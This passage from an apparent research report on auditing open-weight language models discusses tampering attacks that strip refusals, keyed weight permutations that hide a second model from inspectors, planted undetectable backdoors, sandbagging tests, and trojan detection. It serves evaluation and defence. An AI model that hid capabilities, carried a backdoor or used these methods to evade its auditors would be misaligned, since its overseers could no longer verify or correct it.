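An evaluator who uses one set of questions also has to assume that the result carries over to the ability that matters. To check this, Che and colleagues compared scores on WMDP-Bio with scores on a different test of hazardous biology from the UK AI Security Institute, and found a correlation of 0.64. But after they accounted for that correlation, the success of most tampering attacks on WMDP-Bio did little to predict scores on the other test. They conclude that results from tampering attacks can be informative about new attacks but not necessarily about new tasks.

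Part of a model's score on a multiple-choice test may not reflect knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio, so they used two harder versions of the test. One kept only the 868 questions that three other models had not managed to answer from the options alone. The other measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the alternatives. Attacks on the models' internal signals worked surprisingly well on the first version but not on the second, and the researchers suspect that these attacks had taught the models to be good at multiple choice.

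This is unlikely to overturn the results in the table, because most of the tampered scores there are well above 0.46 and the fine-tuning used passages of text rather than multiple-choice questions. But it does mean a rise from 0.26 to, say, 0.40 after tampering would be weak evidence that the model had regained biology knowledge.

### Steps, data and money

A model can pass a tampering test because the attack was too weak. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tuned a defence called Booster to protect Qwen3-8B against a weak fine-tuning attack, limited to 64 steps and with 2 per cent harmful examples. On a scale of harmfulness from 0 to 1, the score after the attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version of the attack, every defended model in that comparison scored at least 0.82. Reporting the 0.07 without the 64-step limit would therefore be badly misleading.

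Hossain and colleagues' main study covered 21 open-weight models and nine tampering attacks. Attackers can adjust many settings, such as how far each training step moves the weights, so a program tried 40 combinations for each attack on each model, or about 7,500 trials in total. The researchers kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general exam by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, one attack on Qwen3-8B lowered its exam accuracy from 59 to 18 per cent, leaving a model that complied with dangerous requests but may have been too damaged to help with them.

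All 21 models had a worst score above 0.74, including five with built-in defences. A few trials on larger models gave similar results, with Llama-3-70B-Instruct reaching 0.93. But the score measures how fully and convincingly a model complies with harmful requests, so it mainly shows that refusals are easy to remove, not how much dangerous knowledge the models had.

The result also depends on who runs the test. According to Casper and colleagues, developers of defences often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples or steps. When other people attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred steps. Casper and colleagues add that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though it is unclear how hard it would be for attackers to get suitable training data.

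O'Brien and colleagues obtained much greater resistance by keeping the knowledge out of the model from the start. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out documents that contained terms associated with hazardous biology. The stricter filter removed about 8 per cent of the main training documents and 9 per cent of those in a shorter final stage. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general abilities. The filtered models still resisted after about 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, while models protected by circuit breaking (another name for representation rerouting) lost their protection much sooner. Even fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles undid the circuit breaking, but it had no effect on the filtered models because they had no suppressed knowledge to recover.

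The attack took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, which would cost roughly $100 if each rents for $3 an hour. It used less than a thousandth as much text as pretraining. The result is impressive compared with earlier defences, but a serious attacker could easily afford $100. O'Brien and colleagues were also testing their own models. They made four long fine-tuning runs at a single learning rate, whereas Hossain and colleagues would have searched 40 combinations of settings.

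O'Brien and colleagues found another weakness when they combined attacks. When they put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models could use it as well as any other model. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this. The model with both protections withstood fine-tuning and supplied text separately, but it failed when the researchers combined them. An evaluator who ran the two attacks separately and reported the higher score would have missed this failure. The researchers note that anyone able to supply the right passage could simply have read it, so the practical help to an attacker may be small. The result still matters for setting an upper limit on a model's capabilities, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of attacks.

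### OpenAI's attack on its own model

The tests described so far took few resources compared with OpenAI's work on gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had published a fine-tuning attack carried out before release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the aim was to cover "a reasonable range of ways" in which someone could feasibly modify the model.

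In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who has technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software, the means to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. That budget is about ten thousand times the estimated cost of the attack on the filtered models.

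The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. To make it better at biology, they trained it to use a web browser, answer biology questions, and find errors that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. To make it better at hacking, they had it attempt 264 competition challenges with access to a computer terminal.

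The biology training helped considerably, partly because the model no longer refused, but the model still beat OpenAI's o3 on only one of four internal tests, by one point. The hacking training made little difference. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and the original model had never refused those tasks. Wallace and colleagues also tried training on successful solutions and letting the model choose among several possible next actions, but none of the extra methods added more than four points.

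The comparison with o3 is more reassuring the further o3 was below the "High" threshold. METR (2025), which reviewed the method, describes o3 as close to the threshold in biology, with scores above the expert level on three of four tests. On a separate set of biology tests run with the organisation SecureBio, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average, so the margin in biology was narrow. The margin in hacking is hard to judge because every model scored zero on the simulated networks unless it received hints, and a test that all models fail can't show how far below a threshold any of them is.

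Wallace and colleagues say they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their specialised data was small and patchy, their tools were basic, and they didn't try further pretraining on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They had some evidence that this further pretraining would not bring a quick gain, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose training data had not been filtered in the same way.

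METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. The review took place under a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI had to approve the published version, and recommendations counted only if OpenAI could carry them out within 14 working days. METR asked what results would have put the model in the "High" category. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see the scores but don't know what score would have stopped the release.

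METR notes that the review did not cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. Its example is a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. Someone with very little money could then start from those weights. The relevant budget for an open-weight model is therefore the combined spending of everyone who improves and republishes it, not just what a single attacker can spend.

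### Random changes near the released weights

Fine-tuning is a directed search for better weights. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tried an undirected one. They added small random numbers to all the weights of a model and checked whether it improved at a task. If s is the score and θ the list of weights, the solution density for a margin m is

δ(m) = probability that s(θ + σε) ≥ s(θ) + m.

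Here ε is a list of random numbers, one per weight, and σ, which was 0.001, sets their typical size. If the density for a margin of 5 points were 0.1, one random change in ten would improve the model by at least 5 points. In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the density rose steadily with model size. The improved versions were specialized, and a change that helped with mathematics often hurt performance in chemistry.

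Gan and Isola generate thousands of variants of a model by adding random noise to its weights, keep the 50 that do best on some sample problems, and have those 50 vote on the answer to each new problem. This mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the vote answered 86.7 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems correctly. Nineteen percentage points of that score came from problems that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong. The method also improved OLMo, whose open training record shows no deliberate sandbagging, so improvement under noise is not enough to show that a model was sandbagging.

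If better models really surround the released weights, that is awkward for evaluators, who test only one point among them. But Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, obtained nearly the same gains without touching the weights. Before choosing each token, a language model computes a score for every token it could produce. Dufour and colleagues added a random number to each token's score:

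new scores = original scores + σε.

Each variant has its own list of random numbers ε, which it uses for every question, so one variant might always lean slightly towards "so" and another towards "therefore". The best 50 variants were selected and their answers combined by vote, as in Gan and Isola's work. On 500 mathematics problems, this raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score from 63.3 to 81.3 per cent, compared with 74.7 per cent for the same number of variants with noise in their weights. With equal numbers of variants, the two methods did not differ significantly in 22 of 28 pairs of model and task, and each was better in three of the other six.

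An even simpler method, taking 50 ordinary random answers from the unchanged model and choosing the most common one, scored 77.7 per cent on the same mathematics problems. Weaker models needed the selection step because too many of their answers were bad. Dufour and colleagues conclude that variety, selection and voting can explain the gains without assuming that there are useful models near the released weights. They don't rule out such models, and they tested language models only up to 7 billion parameters.

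Evaluators should give the released model the same number of attempts and the same voting procedure as the edited model before attributing a higher score to the edit. If the edited model gets 50 attempts and a vote while the released model gets one attempt, part of the difference in their scores comes from the extra attempts.

Noise like this also could not substitute for a key, because it changes each weight by only about 0.001, whereas a key swaps whole neurons.

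### Compression

Many people who run open-weight models compress them first so that they fit on cheaper hardware. Without intending any attack, they end up running models that differ slightly from the ones the developer tested.

The usual way to compress a model is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits and can cancel a small safety edit or exaggerate it. Suppose unlearning moves one weight from 0.52 to 0.54, and a user then rounds it to one decimal place. Both values round to 0.5, so the rounding undoes the edit. If unlearning had instead moved the weight from 0.54 to 0.56, rounding would have turned a change of 0.02 into one of 0.1.

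This happens in real models. Che and colleagues cite work by Zhang and others showing that quantization can make unlearning fail, and Casper and colleagues list quantization among the changes known to impair models' safety. One of Che and colleagues' eleven attacks deleted unimportant weights, which is another common form of compression. Its success on a model predicted fairly well how successful prompt attacks would be. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that numerical precision distorts the evaluation of both protected models and the versions attackers make from them.

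Compression wouldn't help find a keyed configuration, however. If the rounding treats every weight alike, rounding before applying the key gives the same result as rounding after. The hidden model would survive about as well as the visible one and stay hidden. Real quantization methods often use a different scale for each block of weights, so this holds only approximately.

### A limit with its conditions attached

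*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* writes out the kind of claim that a tampering test could support. In slightly simplified notation, it is

s_f( r( a(θ) ) ) ≤ c for every attack a in 𝒜(B) and every format f in ℱ.

The letter a stands for an attack, and 𝒜(B) is the set of all attacks of the stated kinds that are possible with budget B. The function r rounds the weights to the precision at which people will run the model, and ℱ is the set of question formats, such as multiple choice and free answers. The paper covers two kinds of attack, fine-tuning and removing a particular direction from the model's internal signals. The protected model must also keep its other abilities, which rules out a defence like TAR that succeeds by ruining the model.

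A claim about every attack in 𝒜(B) is far more informative than saying that a model "resists tampering", but a test doesn't prove it, because the evaluator has tried only some of those attacks. For fine-tuning, the gap between the worst result found and the worst possible is fairly small if the evaluator has searched widely through the settings and used more resources than the attacker could. Similar attacks gave similar results in Che and colleagues' grid, so it would be unusual for one more variety of fine-tuning to give a very different result.

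These results don't cover secret permutations, because the evaluators never tested any. They were not among Che and colleagues' eleven attacks or Hossain and colleagues' nine, and OpenAI's team only trained gpt-oss further. Casper and colleagues list several kinds of edit that researchers have hardly tested against defences, including merging two models and copying one model's behaviour into another, but they don't list permutations.

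The key brought out the invented biographies, but fine-tuning did not. The evaluator therefore can't argue that fine-tuning would have found anything a permutation could, although this one counterexample doesn't show how often fine-tuning misses something a permutation would find.

Leaving permutations out of a tampering test probably makes no difference for most models, because a random key is of little use unless the developer prepared the model for it during pretraining. But the test can give the same reassuring result whether or not the developer prepared the model in this way.

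## How hard it is to find the key

An evaluator who suspects that a model has a keyed configuration could search for the key. Guo and colleagues imagine an inspector who has the weights, knows how the hiding method works, and has labelled examples of the secret task, but lacks the key. Cryptographers also assume that an attacker lacks only the key when they judge a cipher, because outsiders usually learn how a system works eventually. A real evaluator may know much less, and may not know which task to test.

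Guo and colleagues state the inspector's problem as a yes-or-no question, which they call EXISTS-PERM. Given a network h, labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ), an error measure ℓ and a threshold L, is there a permutation π of the weights such that

( ℓ(h_π(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h_π(xₘ), yₘ) ) / m < L ?

Here h_π is the network after π has rearranged its weights. Guo and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete.

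A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. For EXISTS-PERM the proof is the permutation itself, since anyone can apply it, run the network on the examples and average the errors. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can quickly translate every other problem in NP into it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for all of NP, and most researchers believe that no such method exists (in symbols, P ≠ NP). *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, treats this consequence as a better reason for that belief than the many failed attempts to find a fast method.

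### From a logic puzzle to a network

One can prove that a problem in NP is NP-complete by translating a known NP-complete problem into it. Guo and colleagues used 1-in-3-SAT. In this problem, each clause contains three literals, and each literal is a variable or its negation. The task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause has exactly one true literal.

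The network is one weighted sum, like the four-pixel unit that compared rows or columns. It has one weight per variable, which is 1 if the variable is true and −1 if it is false. A clause becomes an input with 1 for each plain variable and −1 for each negated one, so (v₁, v₂, not v₃) becomes (1, 1, −1). Each true literal adds 1 to the output and each false one subtracts 1, so t true literals give an output of t − (3 − t) = 2t − 3. This equals −1 only when exactly one literal is true. The correct answer for this example is therefore −1, and the error is the output's distance from it.

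Rearranging the weights changes which variables are true but not how many. The inspector therefore needs a separate network for each possible number of true variables:

| True variables | Weights | Output for each distinct arrangement | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1, −1, −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, −3 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 1, −1 | 3, −1, −1 | 4, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the third row, the weight order 1, 1, −1 gives an error of 4. Swapping the last two weights reduces the error to 0. The new order corresponds to setting v₁ and v₃ to true and v₂ to false, which makes v₁ the only true literal in the clause.

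A puzzle with m clauses gives m examples, and each clause without exactly one true literal adds at least 2 to the total error. The average error is therefore below 2/m only if the arrangement solves the whole puzzle, so Guo and colleagues set L to 2/m. Anyone with a fast method for answering EXISTS-PERM could run it on all n + 1 networks for a puzzle with n variables, and so solve any 1-in-3-SAT puzzle quickly. A puzzle with one clause is easy, but large ones are hard because a swap that repairs one clause may break others that share its variables.

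For classification, where the error depends on whether the network picks the right class, Guo and colleagues translated a puzzle about arranging items in a circle. That proof also uses a single weighted sum, and its threshold is again so tight that violating one condition causes failure.

### Worst cases and typical cases

The theorem rules out a method that is fast for every network and every set of examples, unless P = NP. A method could still be fast for nearly all the keys that people would use. Engineers routinely solve large NP-complete logic puzzles, because the puzzles that arise in practice are often much easier than the worst ones. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow remarks that few practical problems still need a fast general method for NP, and the exception he mentions is code-breaking. A good code needs a stronger property than NP-completeness,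 because a key drawn at random must be hard to find.

Random keys can be very easy to find even in the kind of network that the proofs use. Suppose the public weights are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.7, and the inspector has these three examples of the secret task:

- input (1, 0, 0), answer −0.7
- input (0, 1, 0), answer 0.2
- input (0, 0, 1), answer 0.5

The answers are the keyed weights, so the inspector can find the key by comparing them with the public weights. In a network with n different weights, any n independent examples with exact answers would be enough, because the inspector could solve n equations for n unknowns. The theorem also covers examples that don't determine the weights, so this doesn't contradict it.

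The same shortcut doesn't work on a deep network, where many sets of weights perform a task equally well and the examples don't single out the keyed ones. But the theorem doesn't show that the search is hard in a deep network, because the networks in its proofs were never trained and contain no hidden second model. The theorem also allows any rearrangement of individual weights, whereas the key of a Tiered Language Model swaps whole neurons and attention heads between layers. This restriction could make the search easier or harder.

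### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness alone doesn't imply that a problem takes exponential time, so computer scientists relied on a further conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle like 1-in-3-SAT except that each clause needs at least one true literal rather than exactly one. According to the hypothesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least about 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case.

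AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, with proofs that the program Lean has checked. Fortnow explains OpenAI's result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from constants and less important factors, the algorithm takes 2 to the power of

n × (log log n) / √(log n)

steps. The fraction multiplying n eventually shrinks towards zero, so the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. It shrinks extremely slowly, however. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction is 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.32 for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ variables. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis independently, with a core algorithm that a Claude model found without human input.

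EXISTS-PERM is still NP-complete, so a method that solved it in polynomial time would still prove that P = NP. But the argument that it requires exponential time no longer holds. Guo and colleagues' translation turns a puzzle with n variables into networks with n weights, so under the hypothesis the worst searches would have taken time exponential in the number of weights. They may still take that long, since, as Fortnow points out, a false hypothesis can have true consequences.

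The new algorithms don't help anyone find a key. OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT and related problems, and it speeds up another problem only if translating that problem into 3-SAT adds few variables. Fortnow notes that this is why it brings nothing new for the Travelling Salesman problem. Translating a key search would require variables for the new position of every weight, and more for the network's calculations on every example. Even for 3-SAT, the gain is purely theoretical. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a limit far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe (roughly 2²⁶⁶).

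### Choosing the threshold

An inspector also has to choose L, the error below which a rearranged network counts as a hidden model. A high L makes the search easier because more permutations pass, but it also flags networks with no hidden model. Guo and colleagues showed this by calculating permutations to make an ordinary network imitate one trained for another task. The table compares the errors of these rearranged networks with the errors of networks that did have a second task hidden in them.

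| Secret task | Public task | Error with a real hidden network (%) | Error of an innocent network, rearranged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | 7.16 | 9.40 |
| CIFAR10 | SVHN | 6.91 | 8.54 |
| CIFAR10 | GTSRB | 7.52 | 10.49 |
| SVHN | CIFAR10 | 2.61 | 4.64 |
| SVHN | CIFAR100 | 2.55 | 6.98 |
| SVHN | GTSRB | 3.05 | 6.55 |

A threshold of 10 per cent for CIFAR10 would flag two of the three innocent networks. To separate guilty from innocent in every row, the inspector would have to set the threshold within a gap of 1.6 to 4.4 percentage points. The real gap is probably narrower, because Guo and colleagues didn't choose these permutations to minimise the error on the task, and better ones presumably exist. The answer to EXISTS-PERM is yes if any permutation passes, even one that nobody has found, and the lowest error an innocent network could reach by permutation is unknown.

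Limiting the search to keys from a short seed would largely solve this problem. A 256-bit seed can generate at most 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) permutations, a negligible fraction of all possible orders. These almost certainly don't include a permutation tailored to CIFAR10. If nobody had planted a permutation, the search would therefore be very unlikely to find one that passed even a fairly loose threshold, so finding one would be good evidence that somebody had planted it.

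In Tiered Language Models, El Feghali and colleagues trained the keyed configuration on English before giving it any private ability. The inspector could therefore test a candidate key on ordinary English text, without examples of the private ability or even a guess at what it was. The candidate would need about as many swaps as a real key, because a model with only two or three swaps would probably still write good English even if those swaps were wrong.

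### The number of possible keys

El Feghali and colleagues calculated the size of a key by counting the possible keys. For the 650-million-parameter model they got 12.71 KiB, or about 104,000 bits, which means there are about 2¹⁰⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible keys, a number with more than 31,000 digits. The true number is somewhat lower, because their formula also counts swaps within a layer, which the keys don't use. The numbers of swaps they list for this model also imply a smaller total, but it still has well over 10,000 digits. No computer could try more than a negligible fraction of even that many keys.

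If the inspector knows the program that turns a password into a key, the key is only as hard to guess as the password. A password of four random words from a list of 2,000 has 1.6 × 10¹³ possibilities. If applying and testing each candidate took a hundredth of a second, 1,000 processors could try them all in about five years, and 10,000 could do it in six months. A random 256-bit seed would have far too many possibilities to search. Guo and colleagues recommend scrambling the password with a cryptographic hash function before using it, so that similar passwords give unrelated permutations and a nearly correct guess gives no clue to the right one.

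Without such a shortcut, the inspector has to search the permutations. A large number of permutations doesn't necessarily make the search hard. A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, so it has 26! or about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, yet a computer can quickly solve a long enough message. It starts with a random key, swaps two letters at a time, and usually keeps the swaps that make the text look more like English. This works because a partly correct key makes the text partly readable. Guo and colleagues mention this kind of guided random search (Markov chain Monte Carlo) as a possible way to look for a hidden network, but suspect that there are too many permutations. Whether the search could work depends less on the number of permutations than on whether a partly correct key gives a partly working model.

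### Nine tenths of a key

El Feghali and colleagues tested how much of the key is needed, using the 180-million-parameter model that had learned 400 invented biographies. Its key consists of 880 swaps. They applied random subsets of the correct swaps, from 5 to 100 per cent of the key in steps of 5 percentage points, and averaged the results of 100 subsets at each size. Recall stayed near zero until they applied more than 90 per cent of the key, then rose steeply, so someone who knew only 792 of the swaps would have learned almost none of the facts.

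This makes it hard to find the key by adding one swap at a time and measuring how many facts the model recalls. The score would stay flat for nearly the whole search, so an inspector could not use it to tell which swaps were right. The inspector would also need to know some of the facts already to measure recall.

Other measurements might be more informative. El Feghali and colleagues scored both complete answers and single tokens, but counted only the model's most probable choice. The probability of the correct token could rise from one in a million to one in ten without changing either score. They also didn't report how partial keys affect the model's error on English, which a searcher would naturally measure.

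If a correct swap affected some measurement of the model slightly differently from a wrong one, an inspector could look for the correct swaps by testing pairs of neurons separately. A model with 40,000 neurons has about 800 million pairs. At a hundredth of a second per pair, 100 processors could test them all in less than a day. The inspector could then build the key from individual swaps, so the astronomical number of complete keys would hardly matter.

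It may not be so easy, because a single correct swap takes two neurons out of the working public configuration and puts them into a keyed configuration that still lacks hundreds of others. English would probably get worse at first, whether the swap was correct or not, and a searcher who kept only improvements would then never get started. But guided random search can accept temporary setbacks, and correct swaps might do slightly less damage than wrong ones.

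El Feghali and colleagues didn't try a structured search through the permutations. They list it among the attacks that someone with substantial computing power could attempt, along with analysing the model's internal activity and combining clues from the weights with knowledge of the task. They also say they have no cryptographic proof of security. Their partial-key results show that leaking most of the key doesn't necessarily expose the facts, but provide much less evidence about an attacker who starts with no swaps and chooses each one based on its effect.

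### Hidden triggers with a proof

Cryptographers have proved stronger results about a different way of hiding something in a network. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues studied classifiers that give yes-or-no answers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, which lets anyone with a secret key alter an application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The model works as the bank expects for everyone else.

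Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no inspector with a realistic amount of computing time could reliably distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. They proved three results of this kind, each assuming that some mathematical problem is hard.

| Classifier | What the inspector can use | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any | The model's answers to chosen inputs | One-way functions exist |
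| One hidden layer of random cosine units | All the weights and the training data | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case |
| One hidden layer of random ReLU units | All the weights and the training data | The planted clique problem is hard on average |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The lattice problems involve finding short steps between points in a regular grid with very many dimensions. The planted clique problem involves finding a group of points, all connected to one another, that someone has hidden in an otherwise random network. A ReLU unit is a common kind of neuron that outputs zero when the weighted sum of its inputs is negative.

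The lattice result starts from a worst-case assumption, as Guo and colleagues' theorem does, but it also covers randomly drawn keys. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could solve random instances of the problem behind the backdoor could also solve the hardest lattice problems. Guo and colleagues have no comparable link between random keys and the hardest cases of EXISTS-PERM.

These assumptions could turn out to be false, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis did. Recent work has not so far refuted the lattice assumption. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports on four papers about lattice cryptography that Anthropic released on 30 November. One describes a new theoretical attack for quantum computers, which would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support the security of lattice systems.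 On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses did not affect the official American standards for resisting quantum computers, some of which rely on lattices.

When the inspector can see the weights, the results apply only to very simple networks. In these, the weights leading into the hidden layer are random and fixed, and training sets only the weights that combine the layer's outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a similar backdoor could survive ordinary training, which adjusts every layer. Their broader result applies to any classifier, but it assumes that the inspector doesn't look inside it, where the added machinery might be visible.

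Fine-tuning wouldn't necessarily remove a backdoor of that broader kind. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rewrite a network so that it gives the same answers and stays about the same size, but standard training by gradient descent can't change it at all. An evaluator who fine-tuned such a network would at least notice that it hadn't changed and have good reason to be suspicious.

These theorems don't apply to weight keys, because a trigger changes the input, not the weights. A test of the public configuration could therefore find a trigger by chance, though this is very unlikely. A customer who can only send inputs to a company's service can use a trigger but not a key, which requires a copy of the weights. A key can also have a larger effect, bringing out a complete second language model, whereas a trigger in Goldwasser and colleagues' work reverses one yes-or-no answer.

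A comparable theorem for keys would have to show that weights trained for two configurations are indistinguishable from weights trained for one. Tiered Language Models probably don't meet that standard, because private fine-tuning leaves statistical traces in the weights. An inspector might therefore detect that a model has a key without being able to find it.

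## Inspecting the weights and the training record

Good evidence that a model has a keyed configuration would be reason enough for an auditor to delay its release or ask the developer for the key, even if the auditor hasn't unlocked the configuration. The auditor could look for that evidence in the weights or in the training records. It may also be possible to make a key useless without finding out whether one exists.

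Few developers of open-weight models publish the data and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) that researchers would need to study how a model was trained.

### Smaller neurons

The norm of a list of weights is the square root of the sum of their squares, so a neuron with weights 3 and 4 has a norm of 5. El Feghali and colleagues compared the average norms of keyed and unkeyed components in each layer of tiered models that had been through private fine-tuning. Many of the keyed neurons had smaller norms. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed almost no difference, so chance doesn't explain the pattern.

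They then tried to pick out the tier parameters without using the key. They ranked the neurons in each layer by norm and selected the smallest, and did the same with attention heads. They scored the selections with F1, which combines two fractions:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the fraction of the selected components that are keyed, and recall is the fraction of the keyed components that the test selected. Suppose 50 of a layer's 1,000 neurons are keyed, and the test selects 50 neurons, of which 27 are keyed. Precision and recall are then both 27/50, so F1 is 0.54.

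| Components selected | Spanish, one key | Biographies, one key | Three languages, three keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest neurons | 0.522 | 0.543 | 0.333 |
| Smallest attention heads | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| Smallest neurons and heads combined | 0.520 | 0.542 | 0.333 |
| Neurons and heads furthest from their layer's average | 0.325 | 0.336 | 0.413 |

Picking the right number of components at random would give an F1 equal to the share of all components that the key moves. El Feghali and colleagues don't give that share, but it is probably no more than 0.1, since the key moves about 5 per cent of the weights. The best scores are therefore well above chance. The 0.500 for attention heads is weaker evidence than it looks, because a key moves only a handful of heads.

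The test favored the auditor by assuming that the auditor knew how many components the key moves, and that a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights move together. A key that moved other parts of the network would need a different test.

It is also unclear why the keyed neurons are small. One possible cause is the extra term that discourages large changes to the tier parameters during private fine-tuning. El Feghali and colleagues used this term in the runs with one key and switched it off in the run with three keys. They attribute the weaker fingerprint in that run to training several tiers in turn, but the missing term could be part of the reason. They suggest developers could train the keyed and unkeyed neurons to have similar norms. A model without the fingerprint could therefore still have a key, especially if its developer knew about the test.

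Even a perfect list of the keyed neurons would not reveal the key, because the key also specifies which neurons swap places. The number of ways to pair the 1,756 neurons in the smaller model's key has more than 2,400 digits. The list would help someone who tested pairs separately, because it would cut the candidate pairs in a model with 40,000 neurons from about 800 million to 1.5 million. But they could not tell from the list whether the key unlocks Spanish or pathogen design.

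### False alarms on ordinary models

The ranking test can't show whether a model has a hidden tier. It selects as many components as the auditor asks for, so it would return a list of small neurons even from an ordinary model. El Feghali and colleagues don't report how often an ordinary model would appear to have a tier. To find out, somebody would have to reduce the norms to one score per model, choose a threshold, and try the test on many models with and without hidden tiers.

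The false-alarm rate matters a great deal if hidden tiers are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 published models have a hidden tier, and a test detects 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. It would flag 9 models with a tier and about 500 without, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

Research on trojans, as backdoors are also called, suggests how hard it is to build such a test. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme that the American intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2019 to detect them. Statistical analysis of the weights was fast and worked best on small models, when the analysts had a reference set. It worked much less well on large, complex models, where the traces of a trojan were statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion was arguably more successful.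 It works backwards from the model to an input that sets off the hidden behaviour, so it wouldn't find a weight key, which has no such input.

The programme also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that a model picks up by accident, for example by learning to associate cows with grass. These can look like deliberate sabotage. Weight tests for hidden tiers might also produce false positives, because ordinary training can leave some groups of neurons with unusual norms.

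*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) uses a reference set of many clean and poisoned models to train a simple classifier that tells them apart by their weights. The method works particularly well after normalising the weights and subtracting those of a reference model. Nobody has published a comparable set of tiered models, but a small one would be affordable. Training 100 tiered and 100 ordinary models with 180 million parameters each would cost about $58,000, at $3 per processor-hour and 12 hours on eight processors per model. It is doubtful that a classifier trained on them would work on a model a thousand times larger, given how weight analysis fared in the IARPA programme.

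### Reordering neurons as a precaution

Someone who wanted to disable a possible key could shuffle complete neurons within every layer before publishing the weights. This wouldn't change the public configuration's output, but a key that identifies neurons by position would move the wrong ones.

Suppose a layer contains neurons A, B and C in that order, and the key moves the second neuron to another layer. If the layer is shuffled to C, A, B, the key moves A instead of B. A swap would still be correct only if both of its neurons happened to land in their old positions, a chance of about one in nine million in layers of 3,000 neurons. A key with hundreds of swaps would almost certainly have none right, and in El Feghali and colleagues' tests the biographies stayed hidden until more than 90 per cent of the swaps were correct.

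Shuffling takes very little computation, and a website that hosts models could do it to every file it receives. However, every weight is still in the shuffled file, and any model that could be made by rearranging the original can also be made by rearranging the shuffled one. Shuffling therefore doesn't change the highest score that a rearrangement could reach. It does change the instructions for reaching that score, but anyone with the original file can work out the new ones.

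De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2024), in *Find the Lady*, solved this problem for a different purpose. Some companies mark their networks with a hidden signature in particular weights, and a thief can make the signature unreadable by shuffling the neurons. To undo the shuffle, the researchers compared each neuron's incoming weights, a, with those of every neuron in the original layer, b, using the cosine similarity

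S(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The cosine similarity of two lists of weights is the sum of the products of corresponding weights, divided by the product of the two lists' norms. It is 1 if the lists are proportional and usually close to 0 if they are unrelated. Each shuffled neuron goes back to the position of the original neuron it most resembles.

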